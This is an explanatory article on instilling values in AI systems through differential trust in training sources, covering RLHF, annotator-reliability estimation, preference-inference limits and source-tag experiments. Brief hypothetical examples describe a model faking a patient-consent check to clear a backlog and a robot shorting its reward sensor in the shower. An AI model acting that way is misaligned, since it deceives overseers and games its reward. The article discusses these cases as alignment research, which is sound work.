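# Teaching AI systems to trust some training sources more than others, as a way to give them values

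## What it means for an AI system to trust a source

Differential trust means training an AI system to learn more from some sources than from others. A source can be a website, an author, a written set of principles, a person who judges a model's answers, or a reward function that scores them automatically. Sources differ widely in quality, and developers already favour some of them to make models more accurate and useful. A more ambitious idea is to give models values in the same way, by training them to take their standards of conduct mainly from sources that express good values.

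"Trust" here means a measurable difference in how much each source influences a model, and it implies no feeling or attitude. Suppose a language model trains on a handbook of medical ethics and an abusive internet forum. The handbook requires surgeons to get a patient's informed consent before operating. On the forum, users jeer at patients who ask questions and tell doctors to lie to them. If a page of the handbook changes the model's later answers and actions more than a page of the forum does, the model trusts the handbook more.

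### How a language model learns

A language model generates text using patterns learned from other text, and developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to behave in any particular way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that a model at this stage tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training data contain, including harmful ones. Given the opening of a thread from the abusive forum, it will probably continue with more abuse.

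Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. A developer could commission a few hundred replies to anxious patients, all following the handbook.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators therefore compare answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. They usually add a penalty for straying far from the language model's earlier behaviour, because training on the score alone can exploit flaws in the reward model.

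The usual formula for the link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

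The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Say a patient asks about an operation, and a reply that explains the risks scores 2 while a reply that mocks the question scores 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer the first reply about 73 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 times in 100. Training the reward model reverses this calculation, starting from the annotators' recorded choices and adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

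### Where trust can enter

Before pretraining, developers decide how much of each document source to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes teams that filter out harmful content, remove duplicates and adjust how well different topics and sources are represented. All of this amounts to choosing weights. Training lowers a total of the form

$$\sum_i w_{s(i)}\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how badly the model predicts document $i$, and $w_{s(i)}$ is the weight of the source from which the document came. A weight of 0 deletes the forum. A weight of 1 leaves it as the developers found it. A weight of 5 on the handbook has roughly the effect of including five copies.

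Developers can also attach source labels without changing the quantities. These labels, such as web addresses, tags or warnings, state where a document comes from or how good it is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more extensive form of labelling, in which most ordinary text enters training as a record that someone claimed something, with details such as the author, venue and date. Only direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate are stated in plain factual form. A forum post in favour of lying to patients would then count as evidence about what one user wrote on one day. The design is still a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm for converting the text.

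Trust enters once more when developers decide how much each annotator or reward signal counts. The plain Bradley–Terry formula treats all annotators as interchangeable. A common extension, which Liu and colleagues also describe, gives each annotator a reliability parameter $\beta$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, \beta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big).$$

Of the two replies to the patient, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ prefers the considerate one about 95% of the time. An annotator with $\beta = 0.2$ prefers it about 55% of the time, little better than chance, and one with a negative $\beta$ tends to pick the worse reply. The value of $\beta$ also controls how much each judgement changes the reward model. While the model still gives both replies the same score, a choice by the first annotator pushes the scores apart fifteen times as strongly as a choice by the second. (Estimating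 $\beta$ without an answer key is a separate statistical problem.) Liu and colleagues point out that one number per person is a crude summary, because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. For example, a nurse who judges medical replies well may be guessing about contract law.

### Set weights and learned trust

Developers set a source's weight directly when they delete a forum from the training data, repeat a handbook in it, or scale up one annotator's share of the training signal. They can also change that weight later. But they can only do this for sources they have identified and graded, which is hard to do for a whole corpus drawn from across the internet.

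A model has learned trust when training, rather than a setting chosen by hand, leads it to learn more from some sources than others. The main evidence that this happens comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training data with one random string, and statements that contradicted it with another. When the model later trained on new statements, it made more use of those marked with the first string, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for doing so. Ordinary training had changed how strongly the model learned from later documents depending on their labels, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small, the data were artificial, and the researchers have no conclusive explanation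 for it.

They used the word "internalize" for what the model did with the trusted statements. A model internalizes a document when it later treats the content as true in answering related questions, without the document at hand. For values, the definition must also cover treating the content as a guide to conduct. Internalizing differs from memorizing. In these experiments, the model learned to predict trusted and untrusted statements about equally well but still relied more on the trusted ones. A model could likewise learn to imitate the forum perfectly without using it as a guide to treating patients.

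Learned trust could extend to documents that no developer has graded, if they show recognizable signs of where they came from. It is also harder to control than a weight that developers set, because they have to run experiments to find out what the system trusts instead of reading off a number, and the system may learn to trust a source they would never have chosen.

### The proposal as an argument

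The case for giving an AI system values through differential trust runs as follows.

1. Some sources express good values.
2. The system can tell those sources from the rest.
3. The system learns more from them than from the rest.
4. What it learns from them governs its conduct and not only its beliefs.

Each of the four claims needs a different kind of evidence. If all four hold, training can give the system good values even though much of what it reads is bad.

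No experiment can show that the handbook's values are good. Only moral argument or a fair procedure for selecting sources can support that claim, and people disagree about who should select the sources.

Researchers can test directly whether a system can tell sources apart. They record a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a text, and check whether a simple classifier can recover the kind of text from them. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, did this with texts of high and low perceived trustworthiness. They found a clear signal, already present from pretraining, that was most strongly associated with judgements of fairness, certainty and accountability. This is encouraging but limited, because perceived trustworthiness depends on how a text strikes its readers, and a calm, fair-sounding forum post in favour of deceiving patients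 might score well. A model can also register a difference between two texts without learning from them differently. If developers set the weights for the sources, they do the sorting for the system, but they then need a way to tell good sources from bad ones at scale.

To show that a model learns more from the handbook than from the forum, an experimenter has to keep the content the same and vary only the source. Comparing the two as they are would prove little, because they also differ in style, subject and length. A better test is to give one copy of the model a new rule labeled as coming from the handbook, and another copy the same rule labeled as coming from the forum. The experimenter then takes the documents away and asks both copies questions to which the rule is relevant.

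Evidence about conduct is the hardest to get. A model may pass an exam on informed consent and then, while managing a clinic's bookings, tick the consent box itself to clear a backlog. Questions about ethics would miss this, so the test has to put the model in situations where it acts and where following the rule has a drawback. *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a reason to expect a gap between understanding and conduct. Language models trained on human writing may understand human ethics in great detail and still behave only about as well as humans do, because they have also learned to simulate human selfishness.

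Bengio and colleagues want a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. They label text as claims partly so that the system treats any goals expressed in it as evidence to explain, without adopting them. If labelling can keep the system from adopting the forum's contempt for patients, it might also keep it from adopting the handbook's respect for them. The system would then know exactly what medical ethicists recommend but have no tendency to act on it. This is the intended result for a pure predictor, but instilling values requires labels that increase a source's influence on the system's conduct, which is different from improving its knowledge of who said what.

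### Why trust about facts may not carry over to values

A source of facts can build up a track record. If the handbook states that a certain drug lowers blood pressure and a forum user recommends bleach for the same purpose, trials can show who is right. Much of this checking can happen within the training data, where other documents describe patients who took the drug. A model that relies on the handbook will predict those documents better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use "useful" in this sense in their experiments, and give the example that a Wikipedia article helps a model predict more kinds of text than a post on the forum 4chan does. For mathematics and computer code, developers can also check a model's answers automatically and reward it for correct ones.

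The rule that a surgeon must have consent has no comparable record. It helps predict other text only to the extent that other writers share it or describe people who follow it. In a corpus full of abusive forums, contempt for patients would predict much of the text very well, so a model that learns which sources to trust by predicting text may favor values that are common, whether or not they are good. Krasheninnikov and colleagues see a similar danger for facts, since popular conspiracy theories and dominant biases can also look consistent and well supported, although people can eventually check factual claims against the world.

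A model that learns to trust a source's facts might also trust its values when it shouldn't. A source label usually covers a whole document, and an old medical textbook may combine accurate anatomy with advice to hide a bad diagnosis from the patient. A model that learned to rely on the anatomy could absorb the advice too.

Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can check a source of values. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), an essay on dialogue in AI ethics, grants that a procedure for testing moral judgements looks difficult and perhaps impossible, and that even experts on values agree less than scientists do about key facts in their fields. It adds that moral philosophers still test such judgements routinely. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* observes that deferring to experts is normal in many fields but suspicious in morality, and traces the suspicion to the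 fact that moral advisers usually look like our equals. The philosopher Cholbi argues that nobody can establish who counts as a moral expert without relying on moral theory. One possible reply is to watch how people's lives go after they take a source's advice. This test gives some evidence against the forum, whose advice would leave patients frightened and misinformed, but anyone who uses it has already decided which changes in a life count as improvements.

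Released models show a related difference between facts and values under social pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measures how often nine models gave way to misleading pressure on questions they had first answered correctly. On factual questions the average was 31.8 per cent, and more capable models gave way less (a rank correlation of −0.78). On moral questions the average was 37.1 per cent, and capability made no detectable difference (+0.03). Nine models are a small sample, and pressure in conversation is not the same as influence in training. Still, the result counts against the hope that greater capability will by itself improve models' judgement about whom to believe on values as well as facts.

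Some questions that look like questions of value are factual. Coyne separates evidence about whether something is true from evidence about what a community believes or prefers. A good survey can provide the second kind. For example, it can show whether most patients would find a reply offensive, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

The same distinction limits what a reliability parameter can mean. The formula with $\beta$ assumes a single correct ordering of answers, which annotators follow more or less closely. Suppose most annotators think that a doctor should always tell a dying patient the truth, and a few think that the family should decide. A reward model that fits one set of scores to everybody will tend to rate the few as unreliable, even though they may consistently hold a different view. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the central statistical challenge as choosing whether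 to estimate an average of everyone's preferences, those of a subgroup, or each person's own. Coyne adds that annotators sometimes contribute something other than evidence. A representative group can have the authority to decide how a system should behave, which gives developers a reason to follow its decision whether or not they have reason to believe it is correct. High agreement among annotators is a sensible sign of quality when they are reporting facts, but a poor one when they are there to represent a population that disagrees.

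## What theory says can be learned about a source's reliability

How far a report should change someone's belief depends on how much more likely the source is to make that report when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, expresses this in odds:

$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}.$$

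Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the claim that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. If a source is right with probability $p$ whichever answer is true, a "yes" from it multiplies the reader's odds by $p/(1-p)$. A "yes" from a source that is right 90% of the time moves the odds to 9 to 1, a belief of 0.9. One that is right 60% of the time moves belief to 0.6, and one that is right half the time leaves it at 0.5. A source that is right only 30% of the time moves belief to 0.3, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". A reader who started at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would reach only about 0.69 after a "yes" from the 90% source.

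When several sources report and their errors are independent, the fractions multiply, so their logarithms add up. This gives each source a natural voting weight:

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that a vote with these weights is the best rule when the accuracies are known, a result that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) builds on. The 90% source gets a weight of 2.20 and the 60% source a weight of 0.41, so one 90% source should outweigh five 60% sources that contradict it, but not six. A source with accuracy below 50% gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that such weights can cause problems in practice even though they are mathematically optimal. One obvious problem is that people who learn their votes count in reverse can start voting the other way.

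All of this takes the accuracies as given. Developers who collect judgements from hundreds of strangers don't have them.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in medical records when nobody has the patient's true response to check them against. Its method estimates the true responses and each observer's error rates together. Researchers now use it widely for labels from paid annotators.

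It may seem impossible to grade people without an answer key, but how often they agree with each other carries information. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. Ann and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{AB}$ satisfies

$$a_{AB} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B), \quad\text{or}\quad 2a_{AB}-1 = (2p_A-1)(2p_B-1).$$

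Three annotators form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. Say Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. Then

$$(2p_A-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so Ann's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Cal. Nobody has looked up a single answer.

The square root can also be negative, so accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with every true answer reversed, fit the agreement rates equally well. Ruling this out requires assuming that annotators are right more often than not. The method also needs a third annotator, because two annotators give only one equation for two unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to just two annotators, both language models. The researchers used 400 human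 labels to set the starting values and included a prior assumption that each model was usually right.

In its general form, the method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to give each label for each possible true label. The table can describe someone who never misses a dangerous reply but often marks harmless ones as dangerous. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) also describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each annotator has a single accuracy $p_m$. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows.

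1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of "yes" for each item, with every vote weighted by its annotator's log-odds.
4. Estimate the accuracies again from these probabilities, so that an uncertain label counts partly for each answer, and keep alternating until the numbers settle.

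Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximization (EM). It searches for the accuracies and labels that make the observed votes most probable. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones, so the starting guess matters. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it was unclear at first whether the votes were enough to determine the accuracies. Researchers later proved that they are, first for special cases such as the one-coin version and then for the general model. Some of the proofs rely on statistics about triples of annotators, which take a lot of data to estimate.

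These proofs hold only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) names as the model's key assumption. This means that once we know the right answer to a question, learning that Ben got it wrong doesn't change the chance that Cal made the same mistake. Without this assumption, Ann and Ben might agree because both are right or because both read the same misleading website, and we couldn't tell which from how often they agree.

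### The reliability parameter in preference data

Annotators make more mistakes when the two answers they compare are close in quality, and the reliability parameter $\beta$ accounts for this. Suppose an annotator picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. Dividing $e^{\beta r}$ for the chosen answer by the sum for both answers gives the formula from the previous section, $\sigma(\beta\,[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)])$. The log-odds of choosing the higher-scoring answer are $\beta$ times the gap in scores, so $\beta$ is the log-odds weight from the voting rule per point of difference. The annotator with $\beta = 3$ picks the better answer about 95% of the time when the gap is 1, but only about 57% of the time when it is 0.1.

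The scores and the $\beta$ values are both unknown, so developers have to estimate them together. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the answer that annotator $j$ chose in comparison $i$, minus the score of the one they rejected. The fit to the data improves as $\beta_j$ rises at the rate

$$\sum_{i \text{ judged by } j} \Delta_i\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta_j \Delta_i)\big].$$

A choice adds to this sum if it went to the answer that the reward model already scores higher, and subtracts from it otherwise. An annotator therefore gains reliability by agreeing with the current scores, and those scores depend most on the annotators who already have high reliability. This is the same loop as in Dawid and Skene's method, and it has the same mirror image: reversing the sign of every score and every $\beta$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. (So does doubling every $\beta$ and halving every score, which is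 harmless once developers fix a scale.)

The feedback loop gets stronger if developers also use $\beta$ to decide whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose answer should be most informative. Under the formula, people with $\beta$ near zero provide almost no information, so these methods will rarely ask them. This saves money when $\beta$ is low because an annotator is careless, but when it is low because the annotator holds a minority view, the people who could correct the scores get fewer chances to do so.

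### Five annotators and twenty disputed items

Suppose five annotators read 100 replies from doctors to patients and mark each as acceptable or not. They all agree on 80. In each of the other 20, a doctor hides a fatal diagnosis from a patient because the family asked for this, so the annotators' judgments depend on their values. Three annotators mark all 20 as acceptable, and the other two mark all 20 as unacceptable.

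Majority vote supplies the first guess at the labels. The three annotators in the majority match it on all 100 items, so their estimated accuracy is 1. A perfect accuracy would give them infinite weight, so let us cap it at 0.99. The two in the minority match it on 80 items and get 0.80. The weights are

$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.595 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.386.$$

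On each disputed item, the method adds the three yes votes and subtracts the two no votes:

$$3(4.595) - 2(1.386) \approx 11.01, \qquad e^{11.01} \approx 60{,}000.$$

(The exact odds are $99^3/4^2$, or about 60,644 to 1.) The estimated probability that hiding the diagnosis is acceptable is now close to 1, even though the group split 60/40. If all five annotators had kept an accuracy of 0.80, the odds would have been 4 to 1. Further rounds don't help, because the new labels are almost the same as the old ones.

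The arithmetic is correct, so the problem must come from the assumptions. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states that the log-odds rule assumes the issue has only one right answer and each expert votes independently. Under these assumptions, every dissenting vote is an accidental error and every majority vote is new evidence. If the three say yes because they share one moral view, their votes are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Counting each group as one voice, with the same accuracies, gives odds of 99 to 4, or about 25 to 1. Even this calculation assumes too much, since two voices are too few to estimate any accuracies from.

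The votes contain evidence against independence. If the two dissenters made independent mistakes on 20% of items, both would be wrong on about 4 items in 100, and exactly one would be wrong on about 32. Instead, they dissent together 20 times and never separately. A developer who saw this pattern would suspect two camps, but the standard method does not check for it because it treats each annotator's error rate separately.

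The result also depends on the starting guess. If the method begins with the minority's labels, it estimates an accuracy of 0.99 for the two annotators in the minority and 0.80 for the other three. For each disputed item, the odds that hiding the diagnosis is unacceptable are then $99^2/4^3$, or about 153 to 1, so later rounds keep these labels too. The majority's labels fit the votes better overall, but only because they require counting fewer votes as mistakes.

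The method can still suit questions of fact. If the disputed items had been about whether a reply gave the wrong dose, and the two dissenters had made random mistakes, discounting them would have been right. The method depends on disagreement being random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether preference data record genuine preferences, suggest three conditions for treating disagreement this way: annotators understand the question in the same way, they hold stable views, and the task records those views without distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions.

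Judgements about values often don't measure a single, stable quality. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. They also describe annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each annotator may answer consistently and still disagree with the others, because they are judging different qualities.

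This suggests that asking people the same question twice is a better test of carelessness than checking whether they agree with the majority. The two dissenters in the example would pass it. But when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of whose judgements to discount can therefore substantially change conclusions about harm, though this result doesn't show which verdicts were better.

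### Preferences and irrationality

The formula with $\beta$ assumes that people aim at the better answer and miss at random, but real mistakes are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no system, however powerful, can work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

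Armstrong and Mindermann use three objects to describe a person. A policy $\pi$ gives the person's action in every possible situation. A reward function $R$ gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair $(p,R)$ explains the person's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so no further observation could help. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function.

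A nurse puts off her flu vaccination every autumn. Most of us would say she wants to stay healthy but procrastinates. The following explanations predict exactly the same behaviour in every situation.

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless, $(p_\pi, 0)$.
- She values precisely the action she takes at each moment, and always takes the action she values most, $(p_g, R_\pi)$.
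- She hates everything she does, and always picks the action she values least, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$.

Scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that works can be used to compute the policy $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$. The silly explanations add only a few lines of code to $\pi$, so they are among the simplest available. The sensible explanation probably adds much more, because it must also specify how strong each bias is. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and that the influence appears stronger for chocolate than for wine.

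Simplicity also fails to separate the sensible explanation from its exact opposite. If $(p,R)$ explains the nurse's behaviour, then so does $(-p,-R)$, in which she wants the opposite of everything we thought and plans in the opposite way. This second explanation is almost as simple, because it only adds two minus signs. The annotators' scores had the same mirror image, but the assumption that people are usually right ruled it out, and the observer has not made that assumption here.

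Parts of the argument are less secure than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages they consider reasonable. They argue informally that the sensible explanation is complex, and call this a conjecture.

Asking the nurse what she wants helps only if we assume that people usually report their wishes truthfully, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. They see the result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

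The replies all add an assumption. The oldest is that people are rational apart from random noise, as in the formula with $\beta$. This fails for the nurse, because a mistake that she repeats every year looks like a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead build particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer the strength of the bias together with the person's preferences. Their method could show that the nurse wants the vaccination, but it can only detect biases that somebody has thought to include. A more flexible approach, from a paper under review in 2019, starts with a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Others treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach would be extremely hard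 to apply and assumes that human goals match those of evolution.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the result hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A system could be given those assumptions or learn which ones people hold. Treating them as correct would still be a choice, and people don't always share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A wrong assumption can also do harm, because a system may act with great confidence on a mistaken model of someone's preferences.

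### When cross-checks recover the true reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that learns from rewards, some of which are wrong. The paper distinguishes the true reward in each situation from the reward the system observes, which can differ from the true one in any way. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward.

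Without further assumptions, the robot cannot tell which rewards are false. If it distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the false one. For every world it might be in, there is a mirror world in which good and bad situations are swapped and the errors differ so that it observes the same rewards. It will therefore behave identically in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible strategy.

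Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats rewards only as evidence that may be false. They assume that only a few situations give false rewards, that good situations are common, and that the system can move freely between situations. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, the average loss per step can still reach 0.99 out of 1. Treating rewards as evidence doesn't help if the only information about each situation's value comes from that situation, because no other evidence can contradict a false reward.

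Letting the system learn about one situation while it is in another solves this problem. Suppose the robot knows that its sensor may fail in the kitchen or in the bathroom, but not in both. If it observes only the room it is in, and observes that the kitchen is worth 0 and the bathroom is worth 1, either observation could be false. But if in each room it receives reports about both, and both sets of reports give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom, it can conclude that these values are right. For either value to be wrong, the sensor would have to be failing in both rooms.

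Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. The system can learn the true reward everywhere if, for each situation, at least one of two conditions holds.

- It can observe the reward from somewhere that is known to be safe.
- It can observe the reward from more than $2q$ places, where $q$ is the largest number of places that could be corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote, since at most $q$ of the reports can be wrong and the correct ones must all agree.

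Everitt and colleagues compare several ways of learning values on this basis. Ordinary reward learning meets the conditions only if nothing is corrupt, because the reward observed in each situation is evidence only about that situation. A system that watches a human act does better, but it learns mostly about situations within easy reach, and the researchers construct a case in which misreading an action leads it to prefer the wrong situation. Stories can be told almost anywhere about almost any situation, so the system can get many reports on each one. Careful human evaluations can take place in a laboratory where the channel is safe. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations can solve the problem under fairly realistic assumptions, and that systems combining several kinds of evidence are likely to be safest.

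That conclusion covers faulty sensors, which tend to fail in particular places. Everitt and colleagues note that irrational people and biased stories probably need different assumptions. A thousand stories that all present deceiving patients as kind may reach the robot through perfect sensors in a thousand places. If the stories share a bias, the number of corrupt sources rises with the total, so collecting more stories never brings the total above $2q$. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without some limit on corruption, the system can't distinguish a world with no false reports from one where all reports are consistently false.

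The five annotators meet this condition if at most two of them can be wrong about any item. Then $q$ is 2, five is more than $2q$, and the majority must be right. If three of them can be wrong together, we would need at least seven annotators. We can't tell from the votes alone which of these is the case.

When cross-checks aren't available, a system can limit how hard it pursues any one reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse a strategy called quantilization, in which the system picks at random from the situations with high observed rewards instead of choosing the one with the highest. The average loss is at most about 0.06 out of 1 if at most 0.1% of situations give a false reward, good situations are common, and the system can stay in any situation it chooses. The strategy makes the system unlikely to choose a false reward, but doesn't identify which rewards are false. It gives no protection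 against an error that most of the sources share.

### What the results rule out

Together, these results show that a system can't learn whom to trust about values from behaviour, votes or rewards alone, without assumptions about how its sources go wrong. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows all of the person's behaviour, and the mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues produce identical observations however long the system watches.

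These results concern worst cases, including the implausible case of people who want the opposite of everything they pursue. Under modest assumptions, it can still be possible to learn which sources are reliable. If most people are better than chance and err independently, their agreement reveals who is accurate. If some reports come through a channel known to be safe, they can expose errors in the rest.

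How much a few trusted answers help depends on how the system uses them. Suppose an ethics committee rules on 5 of the 20 disputed replies and sides with the minority each time. The majority's accuracy falls to 0.95 and the minority's rises to 0.85, but the odds on the other 15 replies are still about 200 to 1 in favour of the majority, because the 80 easy items outweigh the 5 rulings. If someone marked the items that depend on values, the method could keep a separate accuracy for them. On those items, the majority would have been wrong and the minority right in all five rulings, so the method would favour the minority on the remaining 15. But the rulings are moral judgements, so whoever appoints the committee has already decided whose judgements to trust.

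## Experiments in which models learn which sources are useful

A model can check how reliable a source is if other documents in its training data cover the same claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a dataset in which one source always agreed with the other documents and another never did. They then tested whether the model learned more from new statements by the reliable source.

### The experiment with two tags

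The researchers started with Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a list of 4,000 famous people. For each person, they wrote six short questions with answers, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Separate documents, called definitions, linked each alias to a name. Each contained a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The tags were also random strings, so there was no reason for the model to favor one before training.

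The first round of training mixed definitions with questions and answers. A definition tagged as reliable linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz fitted her. For example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Another definition, tagged as unreliable, linked "abc" to Socrates, but the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. Each definition and each question was a separate document, so the model could connect them only through what it had stored in its parameters. The researchers also gave dates only to the decade or century, because an exact date can identify a person. For example, Alexander the Great is the only famous person known to have been born on 20 July 356 BC.

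The second round contained new definitions and no questions. For example, a definition with the reliable tag might link "bgn" to Darwin, and a definition with the unreliable tag might link "qwe" to Curie. All the definitions were correct, whichever tag they had. The researchers then asked about the new aliases. If the model had internalized the definition of "qwe", it would answer that qwe was a scientist, but in the researchers' illustration the model answers "King".

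Across 20 runs, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag, by a small but statistically significant margin. Each run used new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people into groups, so the result can't depend on a lucky choice of strings. The gap widened when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, though the model gave fewer correct answers overall.

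In the first round, even a source that was wrong every time had some effect on the model. A perfect learner would almost ignore definitions with the unreliable tag, because knowing that abc isn't Socrates still leaves thousands of candidates. But the model did slightly worse on people with a false definition than on people with no definition. The researchers think the model probably associates an alias with a name simply because the two appear side by side.

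One result doesn't fit the idea that the model came to trust the reliable tag. The second round included some definitions with a tag the model had never seen. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers don't know why. The first round may have taught the model to discount the unreliable source without making it trust the reliable one more than an unknown one, at least on this test. The model would then still discount known bad sources, but a bad source could avoid this by using a new tag. When the researchers merged the two rounds into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, so the result may depend on the training schedule.

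### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Real sources are rarely always right or always wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how accurately each tag indicated whether a definition was true. When both tags appeared equally often with true and false definitions, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. This happened even though the training data also included answers that contradicted the false definitions. If a reference work is right 95% of the time, a model could therefore extend much of the trust it learned from the accurate entries to the errors.

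The effect also depended on the order of the tag, the alias and the name. It was strongest when both the tag and the alias came before the name. When the alias came after the name, the model could hardly answer direct questions about the alias, and its answers to them showed no preference between tags. This fits the reversal curse, an earlier finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions and was weaker on other questions. A source label at the end of a document may therefore have less effect than one at the start.

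The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because detecting a false definition requires general knowledge that small models may lack, such as the fact that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with other models and data:

- The larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters showed the effect.
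- A dataset about films, books and other creative works produced it too, though it was smaller on the ordinary questions.
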